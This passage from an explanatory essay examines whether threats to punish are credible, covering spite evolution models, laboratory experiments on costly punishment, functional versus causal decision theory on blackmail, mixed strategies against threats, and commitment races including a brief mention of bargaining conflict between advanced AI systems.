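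The difficulty for this view is that someone who successfully fakes anger does better than someone who feels it. Suppose one entrant in ten enters whatever it expects, and the rest stay away from any incumbent that looks angry. A truly angry incumbent earns 1.7 on average, the same as one that sincerely intends to fight. A mimic earns 1.8, because it gives way when an entrant comes in. If the more profitable type spreads, by imitation or inheritance, real anger becomes rarer until looking angry no longer deters anyone.

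Frank replied that honest types and cheats can coexist, because people check more carefully when cheats are common. To apply this to threats, suppose the entrants who can be deterred can pay 0.05 to find out whether a fierce-looking incumbent is really angry.

| Fierce-looking incumbents who are really angry | What these entrants do | Who earns more |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | Stay out without checking | Mimics |
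| Between 10% and 90% | Check, and come in only against mimics | Angry incumbents |
| Fewer than 10% | Come in without checking | Mimics |

If real anger is at all common among incumbents, the share who have it settles at about 90 per cent. If that share starts below 10 per cent, anger dies out, because so few incumbents would fight that it isn't worth an entrant paying the fee to check. With trust, by contrast, the few honest people go to great lengths to find one another when nearly everyone cheats, according to Collins's summary, because both sides gain from trading. Entrants have no such wish to find an angry incumbent.

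Hirshleifer reached a similar conclusion about a strategy he called SILVER RULE, which resembles tit for tat (answering each act in kind) but is driven by emotion. SILVER RULE loses to rational self-interest in evolutionary competition unless the players who follow it are likely enough to detect when an opponent is selfish.

Collins suggests that mimics may fail because people find them out and stop dealing with them. If so, reputation explains much of their failure.

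### How spite and anger could evolve

Hirshleifer argued that an emotion can survive in competition with rational self-interest only if it brings a material gain, not just because acting on it feels good. Anger brings that gain through deterrence, so a person's temper can benefit him overall even if he loses by every act of revenge. Plain spite may deter nobody, so its gain has to come from another source.

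The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1970 that natural selection can favour harming others at one's own expense if the harm falls mainly on individuals who are less closely related than average. Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, state a more general condition. Let *r* be the extra probability, beyond chance, that an individual meets someone with a different strategy. If spiteful individuals pay *c* to inflict a harm of *h*, spite spreads when

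*r* > *c*/*h*.

If individuals met at random, spiteful and harmless ones would suffer equally from others' spite, and the spiteful ones would also lose *c* by harming others. Because the two types meet more often than they would at random, harmless individuals lose *rh* more to spite than spiteful ones do. Spite spreads when *rh* is greater than *c*.

The condition has the same form as the rule for the spite weight, with *r* in place of *s*. In this simple case, selection favours individuals who act as if they valued other people's losses at *r*. A punishment that costs the punisher 1 and takes 3 from the target needs an *r* above 1/3. The price war would need an *r* above 1, but *r* is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

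Competition for relative standing leads to the same arithmetic. In a group of *N*, someone who gives up *c* to make one rival lose *h* lowers the others' average by *h*/(*N* − 1). He rises relative to that average if 1/(*N* − 1) is more than *c*/*h*. Forber and Smead give 1/(*N* − 1) as the degree of negative assortment that a small population produces, since individuals don't interact with themselves. A punishment that costs 1 and removes 3 raises the punisher's relative standing only in groups of two or three. In a group of 30, the harm would have to be more than 29 times the cost.

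Biologists long disagreed about whether spite occurs in nature, but *Altruism, spite, and greenbeards* (West and Gardner) describes the debate as resolved. *Spite* (Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2001) lists behaviours that researchers had called spiteful but that probably help the animal itself to reproduce. For instance, a male lion that kills cubs can mate with their mother sooner.

### Spite and fair offers

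Forber and Smead applied their condition to a version of the ultimatum game. A proposer offers either half or a tenth of a resource, and a responder accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. If the responder rejects a tenth, the responder loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9, so spite can be advantageous when *r* is above 1/9. If the responder rejects half, each loses 0.5, so spite has no advantage.

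They simulated 10,000 populations from random starting points, with successful strategies becoming more common over time. Each population ended in one of three states.

| *r* | Everyone makes and accepts low offers | Everyone offers half; some would reject less | Some are spiteful; others offer half and accept anything | Average share of fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
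| 0.10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% |

The spiteful individuals make low offers and reject low offers from others. A moderate amount of assortment roughly doubles the share of fair offers, because rejecting a fair offer means giving up too much. Forber and Smead don't count these rejections as punishment, since low offers are common in such populations and nobody is enforcing a standard. They suggest that spite that evolved in single encounters could later have become a basis for punishment, once people kept track of reputations.

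Plain spite can thus have some of the effects of anger when an offence lets the victim hurt the offender at little loss to himself. Someone who takes nine tenths of a sum has more to lose than someone who takes half, and his victim loses less by taking it away.

The model's treatment of assortment is a weak point, and Forber and Smead acknowledge that it may be unrealistic. The model keeps *r* the same however rare a strategy is. If *r* is 0.15 and only one individual in a thousand is spiteful, the others still meet it in at least 15 per cent of their encounters, so it would have about 150 times as many encounters as anyone else. Small populations avoid this problem, but *r* exceeds 1/9 only in groups of fewer than ten. The results are better evidence that spite could help sustain fair offers than that it did so among early humans.

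### Whether this answers the argument

A defender of the pure-loss argument may object that this reply replaces an incumbent that loses by fighting with one that gains. By Schelling's definition, the second incumbent is only giving a warning, since it would want to fight anyway.

The objection is sound for the entry game in its usual form, where the payoff of −1 already includes everything the incumbent cares about. But the argument's premises don't specify what a rational agent wants. They rule out giving up something it values for nothing in return, and an angry incumbent that fights doesn't do that, because it values the entrant's loss. To conclude that a particular firm won't fight, we would have to know its aims, and we can't learn those from its accounts.

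We can make any act look rational by inventing a desire for it afterwards, so this reply risks being too easy. Levine guards against this by assuming that the distribution of attitudes in a population stays the same from one game to another, which lets him estimate it from some games and test it on others. Similarly, an entrant should stay out if it has independent grounds to think that at least half of all incumbents in this position have a spite weight above 1.

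In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz prefers changing an agent's aims to changing its theory of choice. He is criticising Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, which resembles the updateless ones. Its defenders point out that agents who follow it would rarely face blackmail, because they would refuse to pay. Schwarz replies that the same is true of causal decision theorists "with a vengeful streak". If he had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would give it causal decision theory and make it care what happens to others.

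The two designs sometimes behave differently. If an entrant would have come in under either policy, an angry incumbent still fights it, while an incumbent that chooses by policy would leave it alone.

Ross and Dumouchel (2004) raise a different objection in *Emotions as strategic signals*. They argue that Frank's theory depends on Gauthier's idea of constrained maximization, which they think critics have demolished. On that idea, a rational agent sometimes holds back from the act that would serve it best. The objection matters if anger merely stops a person from doing what he still prefers. But if anger changes what he prefers, as in the models above, he needs no constraint because he is doing what he most wants. Collins describes anger this way in *Emotions*, as changing the payoffs of the game and therefore its equilibrium.

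### Whether a calm agent should acquire a temper

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked which tastes a person would choose if he cared only about how useful they were. Someone who blushes when he lies suffers for it at the time, but if others know he blushes, they can trust him. Frank found that the most useful tastes are very different from those in conventional economic models.

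A calm incumbent can ask whether a temper would be worth having. Judged by its present aims, a temper that entrants can recognise is worth having if the chance of failure is below two thirds, as with a contract to fight. Either is worthless if entrants don't know about it. MacIntosh thinks a rational agent revises its aims when that serves them, so he would have the incumbent acquire a temper when these conditions hold.

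But a temper affects all of its owner's dealings, unlike a contract, which applies to one market and then expires. Suppose the incumbent's new anger keeps out a single rival nine times in ten, for an average gain of 1.7, but also draws it into twelve petty quarrels with suppliers and neighbours. If it loses 0.2 in each quarrel, it is 0.7 worse off overall. If the people it punishes are just as quick to anger, each act of revenge may also provoke another, as happened between the Hatfields and the McCoys.

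An agent that can sign enforceable contracts therefore has less reason to make itself angry than one living where there are no courts. It may also be unable to, since most people can't become angry just by deciding that anger would be useful. A firm can more easily hire a manager who already has a bad temper, though this works only if it can't dismiss him when the entrant arrives.

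## What people do when punishing costs them and brings no gain

A temper can make a threat credible only if people actually accept a loss to hurt those who wrong them. Since the 1980s, economists and psychologists have tested this by giving people money and letting them spend some of it to reduce a stranger's earnings. The players are anonymous, so punishers can't build a reputation outside the laboratory. The experimenters also control which players will meet again and what each player finds out.

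### Refusing a low offer

In a one-shot ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer loses money and has no later round in which to recover it. Werner Güth and two colleagues published the first experiment of this kind in 1982, and many later experiments have found that people often reject low offers.

Early studies suggested that raising the stakes had little effect on how often responders refused offers. But in 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported an experiment in north-east India with much larger sums. Responders were less likely to refuse the same proportion of a larger sum, and at the highest stakes the refusal rate approached zero.

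This is hard to reconcile with a theory that gives each person a fixed spite weight. Suppose a proposer offers 20 out of 100. Refusing costs the responder 20 and the proposer 80, so anyone with a spite weight above 1/4 should refuse. With a hundred times as much money, both losses are a hundred times larger and the threshold is still 1/4. Anyone who would refuse 20 out of 100 should therefore refuse 2,000 out of 10,000, but the Indian results suggest that many would take the money. The amount people will pay for revenge doesn't seem to grow in proportion to the sums involved. Someone's willingness to punish when little money is at stake may therefore be a poor guide to whether he would ruin himself to punish an enemy.

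### Punishing strangers in a public goods game

A responder can punish only by rejecting the whole deal, but players in a public goods game with punishment can choose whom to punish and how much. In the usual version, four people each get 20 tokens, which they can keep or contribute to a shared project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the group gains 0.6 overall. Everyone ends up with 20 tokens if nobody contributes, and with 32 if they all contribute everything. The players then see what the others contributed, and can spend a token of their own to take three from someone else.

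If everyone cared only about their own earnings, nobody would punish, so nobody would contribute. In 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published a test of this in which groups changed after every round, so punishers could not expect to gain from improving someone's behavior. People punished anyway, and mostly chose those who had contributed little. Cooperation flourished when players could punish and broke down when they couldn't.

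Fehr called punishment that costs the punisher and brings him no gain "altruistic punishment." Elster (2005) explains that if A punishes B for letting a group down, B may behave better in a later game, which benefits third parties. A punisher who cares about those people might think that benefit worth a token. The pure-loss argument would not apply to him, because his punishment achieves something he values.

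Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, removed most of this benefit by delaying information about punishment. They recruited 132 people from universities around Boston for games of ten rounds with changing groups. After each round, 44 of them learned how much punishment they had received. The other 88 learned only after the tenth round how much they had lost in total, so in their games a punishment in round three could not change anyone's behaviour in round four.

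In an average round, about 35 per cent of players punished someone when news of the punishment came late, compared with about 24 per cent when it came at once. If people punished to reform others, or because they mistakenly felt they were in a lasting relationship, they should have punished less when the news came late. Even in the last round, nearly a third of players punished someone.

The experiment is weak evidence that delaying the news makes people punish more, because only two sessions used immediate news and the sessions varied a great deal. One session of each kind took place on the same day, and both had low contributions. The experiment is much better evidence that delay does not reduce punishment. It doesn't rule out every benefit of punishment to others, since players eventually learned what they had lost and most then played ten more rounds.

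In the delayed version, players contributed about 60 per cent of their tokens in the first round, before anyone had punished anybody, and kept this up although they were not told of any punishments. Fudenberg and Pathak suggest that the players expected others to punish low contributors. That expectation was correct, since someone who contributed 10 tokens fewer than the rest of the group could expect about 2.2 more punishment points and so lose 6.6 tokens.

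### How punishment responds to its price

In experiments by Christopher Anderson and Louis Putterman (2006) and Jeffrey Carpenter (2007), people bought less punishment when it was more expensive. Fudenberg and Pathak cite work showing that punishment becomes more common as each token spent on it does more damage, and that the option to punish cannot sustain cooperation if a token does too little damage.

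The pure-loss argument implies that someone with nothing to gain from punishing should never pay to do it. Someone bound to punish no matter what would buy the same amount of punishment at every price. Most people buy some punishment but buy less as the price rises, as they do with other things they like. This fits the idea that they value the target's loss and weigh it against their own.

Relative to the harm it does, punishing costs less in these experiments than in the entry game. Experimenters commonly let a player pay one token to take two, three or four from someone else, whereas the incumbent loses as much in a price war as the entrant does. People who gladly pay one token to take away three may refuse to pay three to take away three, so a high rate of punishment in the laboratory doesn't imply that many firms would fight.

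### When the target never finds out

In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) let people inflict punishments that the target would never discover, rather than ones the target would learn of later. The punishers were 111 men in Zürich with an average age of 23. In each game, the punisher and a bystander each had 5 Swiss francs, which they could entrust to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied any money they handed over by a number from 2 to 6, and the trustee returned nothing, a quarter or a half. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's earnings, at 0.10 francs for every 0.20 removed.

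In open games, the trustee received a message saying whether the punisher had punished him. In hidden games, he got no message and couldn't work it out from his earnings, because he didn't know how much he had originally received. The punishers had to pass a quiz on this before they began. In a third kind of game, a computer chose what the trustee returned, so the trustee was not to blame for a low return.

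Each punisher played 54 games, always with different people, and one game chosen at random counted for payment. Punishing could therefore never earn them anything, even in the open games. Each possible motive would produce a different pattern of punishment across the three kinds of game, so comparing the games separates the motives. The table shows when someone with each motive would punish a person more for returning nothing than for returning half.

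| Motive | Open game | Hidden game | Computer chooses the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| To change later behaviour | Yes | No | No |
| To make a wrongdoer suffer | Yes | Yes | No |
| To reduce a richer player's earnings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The men punished stingy trustees more than generous ones, even in secret. They also spent more on secret punishment when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had set the return at zero, so dislike of unequal payoffs cannot fully explain the punishment. At least some of the men wanted wrongdoers to lose money and were willing to pay for it.

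Participants punished stingy trustees more in open games, where the trustee would find out, than in hidden ones. The effect size for the amount spent (Cohen's *d*, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large) was 0.99 in open games and 0.74 in hidden ones. They may have spent more in open games to teach the trustee a lesson, for the sake of people he would meet later. But Crockett and colleagues admit that the extra spending could also be more revenge, since knowing he was punished may make the trustee suffer.

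When the trustee had cheated the bystander instead, the same men punished less often and spent less. In hidden games, their spending on this kind of punishment was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Anger at being cheated oneself seems to be a stronger motive than anger on someone else's behalf.

In *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound*, Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues (2013) reported three online studies in which people were no less likely to punish when the target wouldn't know about it. In the first, 74 people imagined watching one player take up to $2 from another. They could then choose $4 for themselves and $4 for the taker, $3 and $1, or $2 and nothing. The first dollar they gave up would therefore take $3 from the taker, and the second only $1 more.

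That was the only one of the three studies in which punishing had a price, and nobody actually paid it. In the third, 180 people played for real money, but the punisher received 10 tokens whatever he decided. Nadelhoffer and colleagues also divided these players among five conditions, about 36 in each, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of secrecy. Their results support the idea that people want wrongdoers to lose money, but provide little evidence of how much people would pay to make that happen.

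A follow-up to this research, *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas*, also did not find that punishment depended on the available information as predicted. The evidence that secrecy reduces punishment is therefore mixed. There is stronger evidence that some people punish in secret, although *Does suffering suffice?* reports this of many people, not most.

The same paper also suggests that people may punish in secret because they are in the habit of guarding their reputations. A review, *Punishment*, describes an experiment that fits this explanation. People who had witnessed an offence against someone else were more likely to punish it when they had an audience, although they would not play again and so had no future partners to deter. If habit explains secret punishment, people may be misapplying a rule that usually serves them well, without getting any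 satisfaction from the target's loss.

### Secret punishment and threats

A threat is meant to work before the offence, so a trustee who expects secret punishment has a reason to return the money, even if he will never know whether a particular punisher reduced his earnings. Fudenberg and Pathak's players contributed under much the same conditions. Crockett and colleagues argue that hidden punishment can't deter, because offenders must know about a punishment before it can change what they do later, but this argument leaves out the effect of expecting to be punished.

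Someone who chooses by policy might punish in secret because being the kind of person who does so would have deterred the trustee. Causal decision theory gives him no such reason, since the trustee had already decided. But someone punishing out of anger could behave in exactly the same way.

Nadelhoffer and colleagues' version is better at excluding the policy explanation. In their secret condition, the offender did not know he was due a payment that someone could reduce, so the prospect of losing it could not have influenced him. Policy choice gives no reason to punish such a person, just as it gives an updateless Bob no reason to punish anyone who had never thought about him. A useful experiment would combine this kind of ignorance with a real cost for punishing.

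### Whether punishing pays

A punisher may recover his costs when the same people keep meeting. Dreber, Rand and colleagues tested this in *Winners don't punish* (2008) with 104 people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, there was a three in four chance of another. A player could cooperate, paying 1 to give his partner 2 (or 3, in a second version), or defect, taking 1 from his partner. In some sessions he had a third option, to punish, paying 1 to make his partner lose 4.

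| Benefit of cooperating to the partner | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Share of moves that were punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

The option to punish produced more cooperation but no significant change in average earnings, because a few punishments were enough to cancel the gains from many acts of cooperation. Cooperating adds 1 to the pair's total in the first version and 2 in the second, defecting only moves money from one player to the other, and punishing subtracts 5. On the figures in the table, the average gain per move in the first version was 0.21 without punishment and 0.14 with it. In the second, it was 0.86 without punishment and 0.90 with it.

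The people who punished most earned the least, and in the first version the top five earners never punished. Dreber and colleagues checked whether the low earners had met worse partners, and found that the two groups also responded differently to defection. High earners usually defected in return, while low earners were more likely to punish. A player whose partner was defecting got 0 by defecting too and −2 by punishing. Compared with defecting, punishing therefore left him 2 worse off and his partner only 3 worse off, a worse ratio than the stated one, in which the punisher pays 1 to take 4 from the partner.

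The winners might still have done worse in a world without punishers. They met a new partner every few rounds, and the partner couldn't tell beforehand whether they would punish. If the fear of punishment made cooperation more common, the winners, like the incumbents who gain by imitating angry ones, benefited from threats that other people paid to carry out.

In the same year, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton reported that, among groups that stayed together for 50 rounds, those that could punish cooperated more and earned more than those that could not. Gächter said in Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that freeloaders behave well once they learn that there are punishers, so people rarely have to punish. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* adds that the good behaviour broke down at the end, when people tried their luck or punished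 with impunity. Backward induction predicts trouble in the last round, but it also predicts that nobody will cooperate in the first.

*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) repeated the comparison over 30 rounds in Melbourne and shows how the length of the game matters. Before punishment, each player earns 20 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, so we can work out how much the group gained from cooperating and how much it lost through punishment.

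| Average per player per round | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in groups that could not punish | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| Extra earnings from higher contributions | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Loss through punishment | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Earnings in groups that could punish | 23.6 | 27.7 |

In the first half of the experiment, punishment cost about as much as it brought in. By the second half, the groups contributed more and needed to punish less, so the gains from punishment were well above its cost. An experiment of ten rounds would have included most of the cost and missed most of the benefit. In Dreber's experiment, pairs played little more than three rounds on average.

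The length of the experiment is only part of the explanation. In the 50-round experiment, players had one anonymous chance to punish in each round, so those punished couldn't tell whom to retaliate against. Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran a third version in which players could see who had punished them and retaliate repeatedly. Contributions in the second half were still high, at 12.5 tokens, but some players got into feuds, and punishment cost each player about 3.2 tokens per round. Average earnings were 24.3, not significantly more than in groups that couldn't punish. It is uncertain how much harm the feuds did, because each version had only ten groups and the difference between 24.3 and 27.7 was not significant either. But Dreber and colleagues also saw punishment provoke counter-punishment.

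In these long games, punishing can bring a gain, since everyone in a stable group can benefit when a freeloader reforms. This supports the reply that punishment can benefit the punisher through its effect on later behaviour. But members who never punish also share the benefit, so each member may do best to let someone else punish.

### Punishing people who cooperate

For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The groups stayed the same for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishing again took three from its target. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. This was rare in Boston, but in some other cities players punished high contributors as much as they punished freeloaders.

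Revenge explains part of this. Players couldn't see who had punished them, but they could guess it was the high contributors. In seven of the cities, people who were punished more in one round clearly spent more on punishing cooperators in the next. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other possible motives, including a taste for dominance, a wish to earn more than others, and resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad.

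Cities with more of this punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Average contributions ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five.

Where players punished cooperators more, freeloaders raised their contributions less after being punished. One explanation from Herrmann and colleagues is that a freeloader has less reason to contribute if people may punish him for contributing too. Similarly, a spiteful incumbent's threat gives a rival no reason to stay out of its market if the incumbent will attack either way.

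Players also punished cooperators more severely in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. But the players were all university students, who may differ from the general population in average age and background, and 16 cities are too few to show which social conditions caused the differences.

In "money burning" experiments, players have no offence to punish, because nobody has had a chance to cooperate or cheat, but they can still pay to destroy other people's money. In 2001 Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald reported that most of their players did so. Many of these players seemed to care whether others deserved their money, however, so some of the apparent spite may have been resentment of an unfair advantage. In 2009 Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh reported that players destroyed far more when random losses could conceal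 who was responsible. Shame or fear of retaliation apparently keeps some people from hurting others for no reason.

In Crockett's experiment, too, a few men punished trustees who had returned half the money. They spent as much on this in hidden games as in open ones, so they do not seem to have been trying to teach the trustees anything.

### Whether the punishers are rational

These experiments are strong evidence that some people would punish even when it could bring them no gain. An entrant who knows nothing about an incumbent's owner should therefore allow for the chance that the owner is one of them. This gives some support to Kreps and Wilson's assumption that entrants have a small doubt about whether the incumbent is calculating, which allows even a calculating incumbent to profit from a reputation. The chance may be slight for a fight as expensive as a price war, and we can't estimate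 how slight from experiments with cheap punishments and small sums.

It is harder to say whether the people who punished were acting rationally, because they could have made the same payment for different reasons. Suppose a man secretly spends 1 franc to take 2 from a trustee who cheated him. He succeeds if he wants the trustee to have less money, but he wastes the franc if he is trying to make the trustee behave better in future, because the trustee will never know he was punished. The man may also be acting out of habit or following a policy of punishing cheats.

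Asking people why they punish may not reveal their motives. Crockett and colleagues had their punishers rate their motives afterwards on a five-point scale. On average, the men rated deterrence 3.06 and retribution only 1.75. Those who gave deterrence a higher rating spent more when the trustee would find out, with a correlation of 0.42. But their retribution ratings were unrelated to how much they spent on secret punishment, with a correlation of 0.02. They may not have understood their own motives, or may have been embarrassed to admit to revenge.

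With a better questionnaire, we might learn what each man was trying to achieve, and whether he had wasted his money by his own standards. That would not settle the dispute between Gauthier and Lewis, who could agree about everything the man wanted and believed and still disagree about whether a policy worth adopting gave him a reason to pay.

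## Whether a rational target would give in to the threat

The replies to the cost argument try to show that a rational agent might carry out a threat. But even an agent that always carries out its threats gains nothing by threatening a target that it knows will refuse.

There are two exceptions. An incumbent that enjoys fighting may fight a stubborn entrant anyway, and one that faces other potential entrants may want to fight this one to deter them. Otherwise, much of the dispute depends on what a rational target would do. Gauthier suspected that it might adopt a policy of resisting threats, and Yudkowsky thought that a well-designed Alice would refuse to pay Bob.

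### Mechanical blackmail

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a blackmailer who has information that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the target can stop it, by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts perfectly how the target would respond to a blackmail letter, and runs the program only if she predicts that the target would pay.

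This target can't dismiss the threat as too costly to carry out, because nobody has to decide whether to do so. Under causal decision theory, a target who has received the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act the agent would be most pleased to learn they had chosen, also recommends paying. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she blackmails people who follow either theory. Before the letter arrives, such people would pay to bind themselves to refuse.

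Functional decision theory is meant to make this unnecessary. Like Yudkowsky's timeless theory, it treats an agent as choosing what its decision procedure concludes wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The blackmailer has already predicted what the target's procedure would do if a letter arrived. She sends one only if the target would pay, in which case it loses $1,000. Under this theory, the target should therefore refuse, even after receiving a letter.

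That last step matters only if the blackmailer can make mistakes, since a perfect predictor would never write to someone who would refuse. Suppose she wrongly blackmails a refuser with probability *e*. A policy of refusing then costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average and one of paying costs $1,000, so refusing is better if *e* is below 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of 0.09 per cent, where refusing costs $900 on average. At that rate, an agent following their theory would refuse even after receiving the letter, and lose $1,000,000. It would pay if the error rate were 0.11 per cent.

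### Paying the dollar

Schwarz calls this kind of advice insane. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face anything similar again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. People who refuse may be less likely to receive such demands, but Schwarz points out that this victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

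A reader replied that someone following functional decision theory would also pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer was fallible enough. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, they would refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz answered that if the blackmailer is reliable enough, a follower of the theory would still accept ruin to save a dollar. He is right about that, though few real blackmailers could be so reliable.

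His objection applies the cost argument to the target. The demand has already been made, refusing can't undo it, and refusing would leave the victim far worse off than paying. If the incumbent should give way once the entrant is in because only the future matters, the victim should pay for the same reason. A victim who refuses because refusing was the best policy in advance can't dismiss the incumbent's threat just because fighting would be a pure loss, since the incumbent could also follow a policy that was best in advance.

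Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who follow their theory end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success. Among people who have already received the demand, those who pay do better, but known refusers may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer demands. Schwarz accepts that selfish agents who follow the theory often do better on average, but he thinks it is fairer to judge a decision theory by how well it handles each problem, however the problem came about. Gauthier and Lewis had much the same disagreement, and Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

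Instead of adopting a new theory, Schwarz proposed giving a causal decision theorist a vengeful streak or, in this case, enough pride to refuse. In the mechanical case, the target would have to value its pride at more than $999,000, the amount it saves by paying.

If a blackmailer sends letters to everyone, a proud target still refuses to pay and loses $1,000,000, while a target that follows functional decision theory pays. Pride may also weaken when there is most to lose, as it seems to have done in the ultimatum games in north-east India. The reader who defended functional decision theory also objected that building pride into an agent confuses what the agent wants with how it should pursue it. Schwarz could answer that people already have some pride, and that nobody has yet stated functional decision theory precisely enough to build an agent that follows it.

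### Giving in some of the time

A target doesn't have to choose between always paying and never paying. It can give in just rarely enough that threatening it doesn't pay.

Consider a game of chicken in which two drivers head towards each other. If one drives straight on and the other swerves, they get 5 and −1. If both swerve, they get 0 each, and if neither does, they get −100 each. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 2 on average, and suppose that both regard this as fair. Now one driver refuses the coin and announces that he will drive straight on. If the other swerves with probability *y*, the threatener's average payoff is

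5*y* − 100(1 − *y*).

This is less than 2 if *y* is below 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. If the target swerves 97 per cent of the time, the threatener averages 1.85 and would have done better to accept the coin. The target averages −3.97 when threatened, compared with −1 if it always swerved and −100 if it never did.

The same method works in the mechanical case if the blackmailer runs the program only when she expects to profit. If a target pays 999 times in 1,000, she collects an average of $999 and loses an average of $1,000 each time she blackmails it, for an average net loss of $1.

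| Target's policy | Average loss if blackmailed | Better than always paying if the chance of being blackmailed anyway is below |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $1,000 | |
| Pay 999 times in 1,000 | $1,999 | 50% |
| Always refuse | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Always refusing is worthwhile only against a blackmailer who almost never makes a mistake, but refusing occasionally is worthwhile even against one who blackmails this target nearly half the time.

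If the threatener would otherwise get nothing, a threat is unprofitable when the target gives in less often than the break-even rate that Bob faced, *c*/(*g* + *c*), which is one third in the entry game. If a fight cost the incumbent 100, the entrant could stay out up to 98 per cent of the time without making the threat profitable, but if a fight cost only 0.1, it would have to stay out less than 5 per cent of the time. The cost of punishing therefore protects the target even if the punisher is certain to carry out the threat, because the higher the cost, the less often the target has to refuse in order to make threats unprofitable.

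The method also applies to unfair offers. Suppose a responder in an ultimatum game over $10 thinks that $5 is fair. If she accepts $4 slightly less than five times in six, the proposer averages slightly less than $5, so he gains nothing by offering her less than half. For the same reason, she can accept $1 slightly less than five times in nine.

To set the right probability, the target has to know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If it doesn't, it has to refuse more often to be safe. It also has to follow the random result. When the result is to go straight on, the driver would still be 99 better off swerving, and if the threatener expects him to swerve, the threat becomes profitable again. Giving in at random reduces the average loss from refusing, but the target still needs a commitment, a temper or a policy to make it carry out the refusals that remain.

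### Threateners who ignore the target's policy

So far, the threatener has predicted the target's response before deciding whether to threaten. It could instead settle on a policy first and let the target respond. In the entry game, suppose the incumbent can bind itself to fight and the entrant can bind itself to enter regardless. The incumbent's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Entrant gives in to threats | Entrant refuses |
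|---|---|---|
| Incumbent threatens | 2, 0 | −1, −1/2 |
| Incumbent doesn't threaten | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |

Two of these outcomes are stable. In one, the entrant is known to refuse, so the incumbent does best not to threaten. In the other, the incumbent is known to threaten whatever happens, so the entrant does best to give in. Each firm wants the other to adjust. The entrant's refusal is itself a threat in Schelling's sense, since entering when a fight is certain would hurt both firms. An argument that rational agents can hold to such declarations therefore applies equally to both firms.

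In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) warned against reasoning as if one moved first when one doesn't. He discussed a rule under which a player judges each strategy by how well it would do if the opponent foresaw it and made the best reply. In the game of chicken, the best reply to driving straight on is to swerve, so a driver who follows the rule drives straight on, and two drivers who both follow it crash.

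Gibbard thought the rule was tempting because people confuse two claims. A driver may reasonably believe that if he is going to drive straight on, his opponent expects it, since both can work out what is rational. It doesn't follow that if he were to drive straight on, his opponent would have expected it and would swerve. If swerving is the rational choice, the opponent expects him to swerve, and driving on would surprise them both.

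A defender of functional decision theory can reply that the second claim is sometimes true. The mechanical blackmailer examines the target's procedure, and would have predicted something else if the procedure had been different. But this depends on the blackmailer basing her decision on the target's, so a blackmailer who sent her letters without examining the target's procedure would not be deterred.

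DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes this objection in a discussion of conflict between advanced AI systems. A common proposal is that an agent should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni asks why the agent should be confident that its opponent will adjust to this policy. The agent chose its policy without adjusting to the opponent's, to avoid being exploited, and the opponent may reason the same way.

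Writers on advanced AI call the result a commitment race. Each side wants to bind itself before it finds out what the other has done, since finding out might give it a reason to yield. Committing first doesn't help if the other side commits before learning of it. A driver who throws away his steering wheel gains nothing if his opponent later does the same without knowing. Each side also has a reason to commit before thinking very carefully, because thinking about the other side is one way of learning what it will do.

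Even well-meaning agents can have this conflict. Suppose two partners have earned $10. The one who did more of the work thinks $7 is his fair share, while the other thinks they should get $5 each. If both have vowed never to accept less than they think is fair, they can't agree, and each regards the other as the bully. Giving in at random reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. If the first partner demands $7, the second will accept with a probability slightly below 5/7, so they will lose the whole $10 more than a quarter of the time.

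### Agents that start from different beliefs

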